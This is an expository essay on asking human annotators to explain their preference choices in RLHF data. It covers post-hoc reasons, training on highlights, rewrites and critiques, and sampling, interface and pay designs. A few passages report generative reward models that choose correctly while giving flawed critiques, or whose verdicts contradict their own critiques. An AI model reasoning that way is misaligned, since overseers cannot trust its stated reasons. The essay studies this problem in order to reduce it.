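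Researchers can also read too much into what annotators write. In one example, Bansal and colleagues say that the annotators who preferred the second answer chose it for its density, but none of the three explanations the paper prints mentions density. Elsewhere they say that annotators generally scored dense answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing answers, which is roughly the reverse of this example. A person or language model summarising thousands of reasons can add a plausible cause of their own, in the way Nisbett and Wilson described.

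### Using a reason that may be invented

An annotator might choose A in the pasta example because it is short, and notice the salt error only while looking for a reason to write. Only some conclusions drawn from the stated reason would then be sound.

| What a company might conclude | Is it still sound if the annotator found the error after choosing? |
|---|---|
| B makes a false claim about salt | Yes, once someone has checked it |
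| The annotator read B as far as the salt sentence | Yes, unless a chatbot wrote the reason |
| The error is why the annotator chose A | No |
| This annotator puts accuracy above friendliness | No |
| B would have won without the error | No |

Asking for reasons can still make annotators more careful, as it seemed to in the search experiment, because that benefit doesn't depend on what they write.

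Even if a stated reason didn't drive the choice, reviewers can still check it as a claim about the answers. If an annotator writes "Says salt restores the boiling point", a reviewer can check in seconds whether the answer says that. Reviewers should also investigate a reason that contradicts the recorded choice, since the cause may be a misclick or a software fault. Agreement between the reason and the choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can also produce reasons for the answer they rejected.

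When training on preference data, developers risk treating an annotator's stated reason as a measure of how much an error affected the choice. If annotators choose mostly by length but cite accuracy, a developer who believes their explanations will wrongly think that training on the data rewards accuracy rather than length.

A company can test what drove the choices by editing the answers. Suppose 80 out of 100 annotators choose A, and 60 of them cite the salt error in B. The company deletes the salt sentence from B and shows the new pair to another 100 people. If 75 of them choose A, the error accounts for a net difference of about five choices. With groups this small, the true figure could be as high as 17, which is still far fewer than the 60 people who cited the error.

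## Do explanations improve the models trained on them?

A reason that an annotator invents after choosing can still point to a real error that a model could learn from. Developers have tried several ways of training on reasons, and invented reasons do less harm with some methods than with others.

### One highlighted sentence, four uses

Suppose the annotator highlights the salt sentence in B, ticks "factually wrong" and writes "Salt barely changes the boiling point".

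Developers can turn the highlight into a local reward. Ordinary RLHF gives B one score for all four paragraphs, which doesn't show which sentence lowered it. With local rewards, the salt sentence might score −1 and every other sentence 0, so training discourages the false claim but not the explanation of air pressure. New answers have no highlights, so developers first train a model to predict where people would put them. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023; a different Wu) called this approach fine-grained RLHF and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault, such as irrelevance or factual error. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, objects that a fixed set of categories is hard to transfer to other tasks.

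The reason can also guide a rewrite. A language model receives B with the highlight and the comment, and corrects the sentence. The corrected B becomes the chosen answer and the original B the rejected one. The two versions have the same tone and nearly the same length, so a model trained on this pair can't fit it by favouring brevity, as it could with A and B.

A third use is training generative reward models, which write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Suppose the annotator chose A because of the salt, and the model chooses A but writes "A is better organised". Training on the choice alone gives the model full reward. Developers who have the annotator's reason can give more credit to a critique that mentions the salt, or train the model to imitate annotators' critiques.

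Finally, the highlight can be an auxiliary target, which the reward model learns to match alongside the click. The software measures how much each part of B affects B's score and adds a penalty if the salt sentence has too little influence. Karalus tried this with simulated robots and a simulated annotator, which compared two clips of movement and marked the moments that mattered to its choice. In three environments, with 700 comparisons in each, the marks could speed up learning. This may not hold for human annotators, who can get bored or invent reasons afterwards.

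Using the explanation as an auxiliary target assumes that the sentence about salt drove the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose by length, the penalty makes the reward model worse at predicting people's choices, though perhaps better at judging answers. The other uses of the explanation require only that the sentence is wrong, whatever the reason for the choice.

### Rewriting what annotators disliked

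CH-Wang and colleagues, whose annotators took only 9% longer when they also marked passages, tested the rewriting approach. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answer difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia articles and AI papers. Four annotators highlighted passages in the answers, using a checklist that the researchers had built from an earlier group's written comments. Across 277 answers, they marked 1,303 passages they disliked, or about 4.7 per answer, and only 145 they liked.

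The same Llama model then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. Each new version and the one before it formed a preference pair, which gave 1,303 pairs. If a step changed more than it should have, the software discarded the whole chain and the model tried again.

To compare ways of using this material, the researchers trained several copies of Llama. Four people judged 263 pairs of the copies' answers to 40 new prompts, and an AI judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The scores are Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

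| What the model trained on | Elo from people | Elo from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1383 | 1355 |
| Finished rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Plain pairs that annotators had ranked | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer against one with the first disliked passage rewritten | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer against the finished rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise rewrites, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
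| All 1,303 stepwise rewrites | 1634 | 1629 |

In the human ratings, the model trained on all the stepwise rewrites leads the one trained on plain pairs by 169 points, an expected win rate of about 73%. The 95% interval is 4 to 247 points, or a win rate from just over 50% to 81%. The AI judge's ratings give a larger and more certain lead (253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291), but its criteria for improvement may match Llama's. The human ratings can't reliably rank the four kinds of rewrite.

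A footnote in the paper understates the paper's result. It says that 9% more annotation time raised the rating from 1612 to 1634, but 1612 is the score for finished rewrites, which also needed the highlights. The score for plain pairs is 1465.

### What else could have produced the gain?

The larger number of pairs isn't the main explanation, because the stepwise method still scored 1620 with only 277. (The paper says the plain-pair model also had 277 pairs. It is unclear where they came from, since 277 answers marked two at a time would yield about 139 comparisons.)

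Extra training probably isn't the explanation either. The models trained on rewritten pairs were first trained to imitate finished rewrites, and the plain-pair model wasn't. That step alone didn't raise the rating (1377, against 1383 for the original model), although it could have prepared the model for the next stage. The plain-pair model also ended up with a different training formula, which seems fair because the researchers tried four formulas on each kind of data and kept whichever worked best.

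The bigger problem is that a language model did the rewriting. Llama might have improved its answers without any highlights, and the before-and-after pairs would still have differed more cleanly than two unrelated answers. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't yet tried replacing the human feedback with a model's. An even more useful control would place the same number of highlights at random. If that version also scored about 1600, the annotators' reading would have contributed nothing to the score.

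The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which passages to mark or which boxes to tick. Their marks could still have helped with training. If an answer has 15 real faults and two people each mark five of them at random, they will have fewer than two in common on average, even though all ten marks are correct. A rewrite only has to improve the answer, whether or not somebody else would have complained about the same sentence.

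Agreement would also be low if the highlights were arbitrary and all the benefit came from the rewriting. The researchers think their annotators would have endorsed many of each other's highlights, but they didn't ask them. An easy test would be to show each annotator a colleague's highlights mixed with randomly chosen sentences and ask which ones they endorse.

### Teaching a reward model to write critiques

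Three papers from 2026 train generative reward models on the reasons annotators gave in HelpSteer3. All three start from the same problem, which is that a model choosing between only two answers can easily make the right choice for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with annotators' and judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had backed 26% of its correct choices with a flawed critique. They trained their own model with a bonus for covering the annotator's main points, and trained a second model to estimate that bonus for pairs without a human critique.

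In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split each human reason into separate points. They multiplied the reward for matching those points by the reward for making the right choice, so a model had to do both. When they rewarded only matching the points, the model produced verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a helper model to list the points a good critique should cover, then scored critiques against the list:

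score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

For the pasta pair, the list might include the false claim about salt, A's correct advice and B's good explanation of air pressure. A critique that catches the salt error, omits A's advice and misstates the explanation scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it does.

| Source | Reward model | Average with clicks only | Average with human reasons |
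|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| *EnGRICH* | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |

The papers average different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row. The 63.4% is recalculated from the seven scores in the paper, which incorrectly lists their average as 64.8%. The correction reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9.

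All five gaps favour using reasons, and in each case the click-only model had the same starting point. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the method. When Li and colleagues reran the bonus method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, it scored 0.3 points higher than clicks alone on one model and 0.2 lower on the other. Researchers don't always tune other people's methods as carefully as their own, so these results may slightly understate how well the bonus method works.

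Reasons also helped little when they affected only the pairs they came with. *EnGRICH* had human critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 pairs. When critique scoring was limited to those 12,000, the Gemma model averaged 67.4%, the same as with no reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that using critique scoring for only some pairs was worse than ignoring the reasons, perhaps because similar critiques then received different rewards. In both papers, the gains came from using another model to apply the annotators' criteria to the remaining pairs.

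The best evidence that the human reasons themselves help comes from Li and colleagues, who kept all 60,000 pairs and clicks but varied the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Performance rose with the number of critiques. However, a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had turned each critique into a list of points, so the model's contribution increased along with the annotators'. Separating the two would require having Qwen3.7-Max write lists for the same pairs without seeing the critiques.

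Better reward models are useful mainly if they produce better assistants. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, an assistant trained with the reason-based reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing prompts, against 62.0% with the click-only one. On other difficult prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a larger benefit. AI judges preferred the assistant trained with reasons in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so extra length doesn't explain the preference. But when Li and colleagues trained an assistant with their rerun of that method, it scored 19.7% on a similar test, barely above the 19.2% for clicks alone.

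### Which datasets contain human reasons?

The critique papers all use HelpSteer3, so their results come from one group of annotators. Few other recent preference datasets include human explanations on a large scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Reasons | Required? | Did its creators show a training gain from them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 | One or two sentences per judgment | Yes | No, but later papers did |
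| HelpSteer3 feedback (2025) | Over 7,000 | 50 to 250 words per answer | Yes | They trained a critic and an editor on them |
| Community Alignment (2026 version) | 3,603 | Free text on 44% of comparisons | Not on every comparison | No |
| CH-Wang and colleagues (2025) | 4 | Highlights and checkboxes | Yes, but annotators decided how many | Yes, with the doubts above |

The two HelpSteer3 rows describe the same project. Wang and colleagues had annotators write 50 to 250 words about each answer as well as a short explanation of each preference, for a total of 110 to 550 words per pair. The reward models in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper learned only from the resulting preferences.

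Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, used the longer comments to train one model to write feedback like the annotators' and another to edit answers in response to it. A system combining the two models scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. The score also reflects the many drafts, critiques and edits the system can generate for each question.

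*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. Roughly 103,000 of them include a written reason. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, went through training and attention tests, and knew only their hourly pay, not a rate per item. Human auditors checked the explanations. The paper's training experiments test ways to generate more varied answers for people to choose from. They don't use the written reasons, so the paper doesn't test whether one of the largest collections of human explanations improves models trained on it.

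### When a model writes the reasons

Zhang and colleagues cite work by Just and colleagues, who added reasons to direct preference optimization, as a way to use those explanations. Language models wrote the reasons in that work, so a gain may show that extra text helps training, but it doesn't show whether annotators' reasons are good enough or worth their time.

In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, the best conventional reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and a generative one that wrote critiques first scored 84.2%. This difference doesn't show that training on annotators' explanations helps, because the generative model learned to write critiques from the preferences alone. It also started from a different language model and used over 100 times as much computation per judgment.

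If machine-written reasons work, a company might not need to ask annotators for any. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues against this because the best of the 19 models it tested recovered only about 40% of the points that annotators made. But the test let each model make only about five points and compared them with one set of human reasons. CH-Wang's annotators rarely marked the same passages, so a second annotator might not have done much better than the models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may match people more closely.

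### Do lazy reasons do harm?

None of these papers deliberately trained a model on low-effort reasons, and several removed suspect ones first. The HelpSteer3 team filtered out outlying judgments, as it had for HelpSteer2. For its benchmark, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* kept only reasons containing three to seven points, because shorter and longer lists were often poor work. It also dropped generic remarks when splitting the reasons into points. The published gains therefore come from cleaned data, but a company also pays for the reasons it discards.

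Even sincere explanations can make a model worse if a developer uses them badly. When Li and colleagues simply trained models to imitate the HelpSteer3 critiques, Gemma3-12B improved from 63.1% to 65.2%, but Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. Perhaps people leave out steps that a small model needs to write down.

Training a model to match a stock phrase such as "clearer and more detailed" would probably do more harm than deleting the phrase, which wastes only the money already spent on it. Models already drift towards such phrases when they are trained only on which answer the annotator chose. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that under this kind of training, the share of critique points that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also included human reasons, the share fell to 0.05%. Part of that fall reflects the cleaning, since the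 researchers had already removed vague remarks from the reasons the model had to match. Had they left them in, the model could have been rewarded for repeating them.

Training on rewrites can harm the assistant if many careless annotators make the same mistake. An annotator in a hurry might highlight a good opening line and tick "too wordy". The rewriting model then trims the line, and the trimmed version enters the training data as an improvement. One such pair hardly matters, but the opening line is the easiest to mark, so many of them will choose it and the assistant could learn to write clipped openings. Random highlights would do less harm because the resulting edits wouldn't all change the assistant's writing in the same way.

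An experiment could test whether low-effort reasons harm a model or just fail to help it. A researcher could make two copies of HelpSteer3, keeping the annotators' choices unchanged, and replace a fifth of the reasons with stock phrases in one copy and with reasons from unrelated response pairs in the other. If a model trained on either copy did worse than one trained only on the choices, the harm from the bad reasons would have outweighed the benefit of the good ones.

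Careless work can even be useful if the developer can identify it. When annotators edited answers for HelpSteer3, some ignored the feedback they were supposed to follow. Their edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because deleting text is easier than writing it. They paired the bad edits with good edits of the same answers and used the pairs to train a model to recognize poor edits.

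## How can an interface ask for reasons without wearing annotators out?

A company can ask for fewer or easier reasons, or it can make the comparison easier. Researchers have tested few of these designs on people comparing AI answers, so much of the evidence comes from surveys, classrooms and simpler labelling jobs.

### Excerpt, checkbox or free text

Annotators can express almost anything in free text, but somebody has to read it. Excerpts are easier to check, because software can confirm that the passage comes from the answer being judged and compare it with what other annotators marked. Checkboxes are the easiest to count, but a tick next to "factual error" doesn't identify the error, so a reviewer has to read the whole answer to verify it.

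Excerpts did slightly better in the accuracy experiments, though no experiment compared the forms directly. A sensible compromise is to have annotators highlight the passage that mattered most and tick what is good or bad about it. The checklist needs to include "something is missing" and "matter of taste", or annotators with nothing to highlight will have to invent something.

Free text is most useful early on, when the company doesn't yet know what belongs on the list. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, describe this as one of the main traditional uses of open questions in surveys. The pilot can be small. If a criterion decides 2% of comparisons and annotators mention it whenever it does, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 200 written reasons will include it.

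### Asking about a random sample

In 1966 the survey researcher Howard Schuman proposed the random probe, in which everyone answers all the fixed-choice questions but explains only a few answers, which the researcher picks at random. In Schuman's original study, each respondent explained 10 of 200 answers (Smith, 1988, *Random Probes of GSS Questions*). Because the selection is random, the explanations represent the whole sample.

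Suppose annotators make 20,000 choices and a fifth of their reasons would mention a factual error. A company that collects 2,000 reasons can estimate that share to within about 1.8 percentage points. Collecting all 20,000 would narrow the margin to about 0.6 points, for ten times the work. (Both margins would be wider in practice, because each annotator writes many reasons.)

Schuman also tested the explanations by having a coder read each one and guess which fixed answer the person gave. Smith repeated this test with the 1984 General Social Survey, in which each American respondent explained an answer to one of 25 questions. The guess was right in 87% of cases, the same rate as in Schuman's study, and wrong in 4%. In the remaining cases, the explanation was missing or too unclear to support a guess. The share of correct guesses ranged from 55% on political ideology to more than 95% on the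 easiest questions.

Many failures had innocent causes. For example, when asked about walking alone at night, one respondent who was afraid and another who was not both gave the reason that their neighbourhood was quiet.

A company could run the same test by having a reviewer guess the hidden choice from the annotator's reasons. If the reviewer often guesses wrong, annotators may be struggling to explain themselves, or the software may be storing the wrong choice. Singer and Couper found this way that a coding mistake in their own data had switched the people willing to take part in a survey with those who refused. A high success rate is weaker evidence, since people also write convincing reasons for answers they rejected.

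Sampling is less suitable when the company wants to train a model on a reason for every pair. It may still be enough, since *EnGRICH* improved its reward models with human critiques for only a fifth of the pairs.

### Why the sample should be announced

The company should tell annotators at the start that they will have to explain about one choice in ten, and that they will find out which ones only after choosing. This gives them a motive to think about every pair, though they write about only a tenth of them. An unexpected request for a reason can't make someone more careful about a choice they have already made. This fits the research on accountability, which found that accountability helps most when people know about it before they make up their minds.

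The chance that someone will read the reason is what deters carelessness. Suppose annotators make 20,000 choices and reviewers have time to read 2,000 reasons. If annotators explain every choice, each reason has a one-in-ten chance of being read. If the interface instead asks for reasons on 2,000 choices picked at random, and reviewers read them all, each choice still has a one-in-ten chance of being explained and reviewed. The deterrent is the same, and at 30 seconds a reason, annotators spend 150 fewer hours writing.

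Teachers use a similar system when students mark each other's work. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes software in which teaching assistants mark a random selection of assignments, then grade the students' reviews of those assignments out of ten. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023), a review of research on students who create and assess course material, cites work showing that even random checks can give reviewers an incentive to be diligent. Because expert marks are expensive, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) looks mathematically for the lowest chance of a check that still makes honest reviewing worthwhile.

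These systems rely on an expert mark that everyone accepts. On a question of taste, a reviewer can tell whether an annotator's reason fits the two answers but not whether the choice was right. Telling annotators that a sample of their work will be checked could plausibly work in preference annotation, but there seems to be no published experiment on it.

An annotator could also click without reading, then go back and read only when asked for a reason. If reading takes 100 seconds, this cuts the average reading time to 10 seconds a pair. The software should therefore save both the first click and any later change. When one answer is clearly better, someone who clicked at random will want to change about half of the choices they have to explain.

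### A plan for 10,000 pairs

Reasons are especially useful when annotators disagree, because they may show that one person missed an error, that two people value different things, or that the guidelines are unclear. If the company already collects several judgments per pair, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3, it can find these disagreements without collecting more.

Suppose two annotators judge each of 10,000 pairs, disagree on 30% of them, and take 30 seconds to write a reason.

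| Pairs on which both annotators explain their choice | Number of pairs | Number of reasons | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 20,000 | 167 hours |
| 10% random sample | 1,000 | 2,000 | 17 hours |
| Disputed pairs | 3,000 | 6,000 | 50 hours |
| Random sample and disputed pairs | 3,700 | 7,400 | 62 hours |

The combined plan covers 3,700 pairs instead of 4,000 because about 300 of the sampled pairs will also be in dispute. It saves 105 hours compared with asking for a reason on every pair, or about $1,600 at $15 an hour and $6,300 at $60.

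The 30% is an assumption. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80% of pairs, above the 60% to 75% range the paper gives for comparison. If annotators disagreed on 40% of pairs, the combined plan would take 77 hours. Some tasks produce far more disagreement. For *MER 2026* (2026), three annotators compared two descriptions of the emotions in a video and chose one or called a tie. They reached consensus on only about 380 of 1,000 samples.

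More seriously, the 62 hours covers only the writing. The company learns of a dispute only after the second annotator has chosen, and by then the first may have judged dozens of other pairs. If both annotators have to reread the 2,700 disputed pairs outside the random sample, that adds 5,400 readings. At 70 seconds each, these cancel the entire saving. If the two answers in a pair total 400 words, each reading takes about 96 seconds and the total rises to 206 hours, compared with 167 hours to explain every choice on the spot.

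The company can avoid much of this by asking the second annotator for a reason immediately, since the software has already recorded the first annotator's choice. Then only the first annotator has to come back, and the total falls to 134 hours. If the company doesn't call the first annotator back, it needs 4,700 reasons and 39 hours, but it hears only one side of most disputes.

Asking annotators to explain disputed choices also rewards conformity. Suppose an annotator prefers A but knows that 80% of colleagues would choose B. Under the combined plan, the annotator will be asked for a reason 82% of the time after choosing A, but only 28% of the time after choosing B. Annotators who notice this can save effort by choosing whatever they expect most colleagues to choose, and the disputes the company wanted to study will disappear from its data.

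Second annotators could also usually infer from an immediate request that a colleague had disagreed, because about 81% of the requests they receive would concern disputed pairs. Raising the random sample to 30% would lower that figure to 59% but increase the writing time to 85 hours. It may be better to give disputed pairs to a third annotator who doesn't know about the dispute and explains every choice as part of a separate job. That person can also break the tie, though they can't report what either of the others was thinking.

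### When to ask, and after which choices

Annotators should know before they choose that they may have to give a reason. They should write it immediately after choosing, with both answers still on the screen and their choice clearly marked. This should reduce two kinds of confusion found in experiments. Survey respondents who explained their answers later included material from other questions, and most people in Wu's study didn't object when the screen showed a rejected answer as their choice. Asking annotators for their criteria before they choose suits tasks with professional standards they already know, but it is riskier for matters of taste.

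Even an optional reason box may affect annotators' choices. Singer and Couper describe a Dutch web experiment in which half the respondents could explain their answers to questions about immigrants. Those offered the box expressed more positive views, perhaps because it made them think harder. A company that adds a reason box halfway through a project should check whether annotators' choices have shifted before combining the two halves of the data.

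Given what happened with filter questions, the chance of having to explain shouldn't depend on which answer an annotator picks, how strongly they prefer it, or whether they call a tie. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) varies the chance of a check according to a student's answer, but students in that system can earn a reward only when someone checks their work. Annotators gain nothing from being asked for a reason, so they have a motive to avoid it.

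An annotator who presses a single "unsure" button may have understood both answers and found them equally good, or may not know enough to judge. These should be separate buttons, because a developer can train on a real tie. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) counts having no preference as half a vote for each side and excludes "can't tell" responses from its data. Under the usual Bradley-Terry loss, the loss on a tie is 0.81 if a reward model scores the answers one point apart and 0.69 if it scores them equally, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together.

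When an annotator clicks "I can't judge this", the software can send the pair to someone with the right expertise. Clicking the button should be as likely to trigger a follow-up question as giving any other response. If one annotator uses it on 25% of pairs and colleagues use it on 5% of the same pairs, a supervisor should ask why before assuming laziness. That annotator may be the only one who admits to not understanding the code in those pairs.

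### Session length, pay and feedback

Forty comparisons at 150 seconds each take 100 minutes. Asking for a 30-second reason on every comparison adds 20 minutes, while asking on a 10% sample adds two. Survey research doesn't establish a safe maximum length for annotation sessions, but a company can look for its own by shuffling the pairs and spreading gold questions evenly through each session. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% four times out of five, it would need roughly 1,100 gold answers from each half of the session, or 11 per half from each of 100 annotators.

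If annotators earn a fixed amount per comparison, the company should pay separately for the time it takes to give a reason. Otherwise, annotators who have to explain their choices will earn less for their time. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* reports a field experiment at a data-entry business that switched from hourly pay to piece rates. Workers produced more, and quality could improve if there was enough monitoring. Monitoring would be harder and more expensive for preference work than for data entry, which has right answers that a supervisor can check cheaply.

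Not everyone needs close monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports that many telemarketing staff didn't cheat more when their employer checked them less. Staff whose attitude to the company was below the median logged 79% more bad calls than the others. Their attitude may have led to the bad calls, but cheating may instead have worsened their attitude, or a bad manager may have caused both.

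Replying to a few of the reasons is an easy way to show annotators that a reviewer reads them. The most useful replies point out something the annotator can verify, such as a false claim they missed. If the reviewer writes "I preferred B", annotators will start trying to predict the reviewer's taste.

### Making the comparison easier

Annotators also tire because they have to hold two long answers in mind at once. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to break the answers into short claims, each containing one piece of information. Claims that seem less relevant to the user's question appear in paler text. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, and annotators can still read the originals.

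In the pasta example, the claim that salt restores the boiling point would appear on its own line instead of in the middle of four paragraphs. That should make it easier to notice, unless the software rates salt as barely relevant to altitude and fades the claim.

The researchers recruited 160 people on Prolific, each of whom made five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary one. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, and the researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the dataset's existing label.

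| Result | Ordinary interface | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | – | 18 seconds longer |

The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who rated themselves completely certain. This suggests that the interface helps most when people are unsure, but people gave those ratings after using it, so the interface could have affected who was excluded.

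If the result holds, DxHF is worth the extra time. A majority vote of three independent annotators who are each right 61.6% of the time would be correct 67.1% of the time. DxHF almost matches that accuracy with one annotator spending 18 extra seconds per judgment. Using it for all 20,000 judgments in the plan above would add 100 hours, which is less than writing a reason for each would take.

But the study used only ten pairs, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on the result. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with HH-RLHF's labels, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. The study also excluded pairs in which one answer was much longer, so it can't show whether the interface stops people from choosing by length.

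A follow-up with 36 people tested simpler versions. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63.0% without the shading. Each person made three comparisons with each version, or 108 per version, so people got only one more comparison right with the full interface than without the lines. A company on a tight budget could reasonably leave the lines out.

Shi and colleagues say the interface isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that people might not read "the text as a whole". Others found the interface distracting on simple questions, which is a reason to let annotators switch it on when they need it, as they can in this design.

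### Training annotators and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training people or asking them a different question could change how they compare options without changing what they want. Participants judged short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

One path might collect a coin but lead away from the destination, while another skips the coin and leads straight there. The first has earned more points so far, but the second reflects better decisions. An algorithm that learns from people's choices relies on an assumption about whether they are judging points or decisions, and it will learn the wrong lesson if that assumption is wrong.

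Training worked well on the original task. With ten people in each group, those who learned to add up the points judged more by points, and those who learned to assess decisions judged more by decisions. The researchers then trained new groups on the delivery task and had them judge a spaceship game. The points training also worked there, but the decision training had no clear effect. People given the decision training also reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game had tired them out.

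Changing only the question had smaller effects. The neutral version asked, "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no statistically clear difference. In a version of the game that involved chance, one reworded question moved people significantly towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

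These groups had only nine or ten people each, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Grid paths are also much simpler than chatbot answers. Still, rewording a question takes little effort and adds no work for annotators. Wang and colleagues gave specific instructions of this kind for HelpSteer3, asking annotators to check whether code had enough comments and to mark down answers in the wrong language.

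Getting annotators to follow a rule doesn't guarantee better data. On the original delivery task, reward models learned from the choices of people trained to count points were worse than models learned from the choices of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in learning from choices based on points. A company should therefore test new wording on a few hundred pairs and check both the resulting model and how well annotators complied.

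### Letting a model write the first draft

A language model that suggests a label or drafts a reason for annotators to correct seems likely to save them time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested suggested labels with 410 annotators. The main task was to label excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about health and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes.

Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The experiment therefore found no time saving, but it doesn't show that suggestions slow people down, because annotators who saw them also had to rate them, which may account for the extra time.

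The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. Without them, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With them, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Annotators also felt more confident, though they did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

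Some of the added labels may have been right. With 20 themes to consider, people working alone probably overlooked a few, and a suggestion could have reminded them. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how many of the changes were improvements. Either way, the assisted labels are a problem for a developer who buys human judgments to find out where people differ from the model. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model's own labels hadn't changed.

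Drafted reasons can also change people's judgments. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. Each answer came with arguments by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both. On one set of questions, about social situations, correct answers averaged 3.84 with an argument in favour and 2.72 with an argument against. Wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 1.85. The arguments contained no new evidence, and the questions needed only everyday knowledge.

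More surprisingly, arguments in favour of correct answers seemed to lower their ratings, by 0.26 points compared with an earlier study in which people saw no argument. The researchers suggest that defending something obvious makes it look doubtful. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence for the gap between arguments for and against, because it comes from comparing two studies rather than conditions within one. When people saw both arguments, correct answers still scored 0.75 points lower than in the earlier study.

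If annotators read a model's draft of the reason before choosing, their choices will partly reflect the draft. If they all see the same draft, they will also agree more often, and the company may mistake this for better work. It is safer for the annotator to choose and mark a passage first, and for the model then to draft a sentence from the choice and the marked passage. The draft then can't influence the original choice, though annotators may still approve a sentence they wouldn't have written. If the company leaves a random tenth of the work without drafts, it can measure how much the drafts change the reasons.

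### Matching the design to the purpose

The best design depends on how the annotators' reasons will be used. The recommendations below combine the evidence with some guesswork, and the last column lists the main doubt about each.

| Purpose | What to ask for | Which pairs | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make choices more careful | A highlighted passage and a tick for what is good or bad about it | An announced random sample, perhaps 10% | The accuracy experiments asked for a reason every time or nearly so |
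| Check individual annotators | A highlighted passage or one specific sentence | An announced random sample, alongside gold questions | A chatbot can supply a good reason |
| Learn which qualities people value | Free text in a pilot, then checkboxes | A random sample | The stated reason may not have driven the choice |
| Repair unclear guidelines | Free text from both sides | Disputed pairs, mixed with random ones | Re-reading can cost more than the writing saves |
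| Train a reward model | Specific comments or highlighted faults | As many varied pairs as the budget allows | Models may be able to write equally useful reasons |
| Record personal taste | Only the choice, its strength and a "tie" option | A small random sample, to catch misunderstandings | Even an occasional request may favour choices that are easy to defend |
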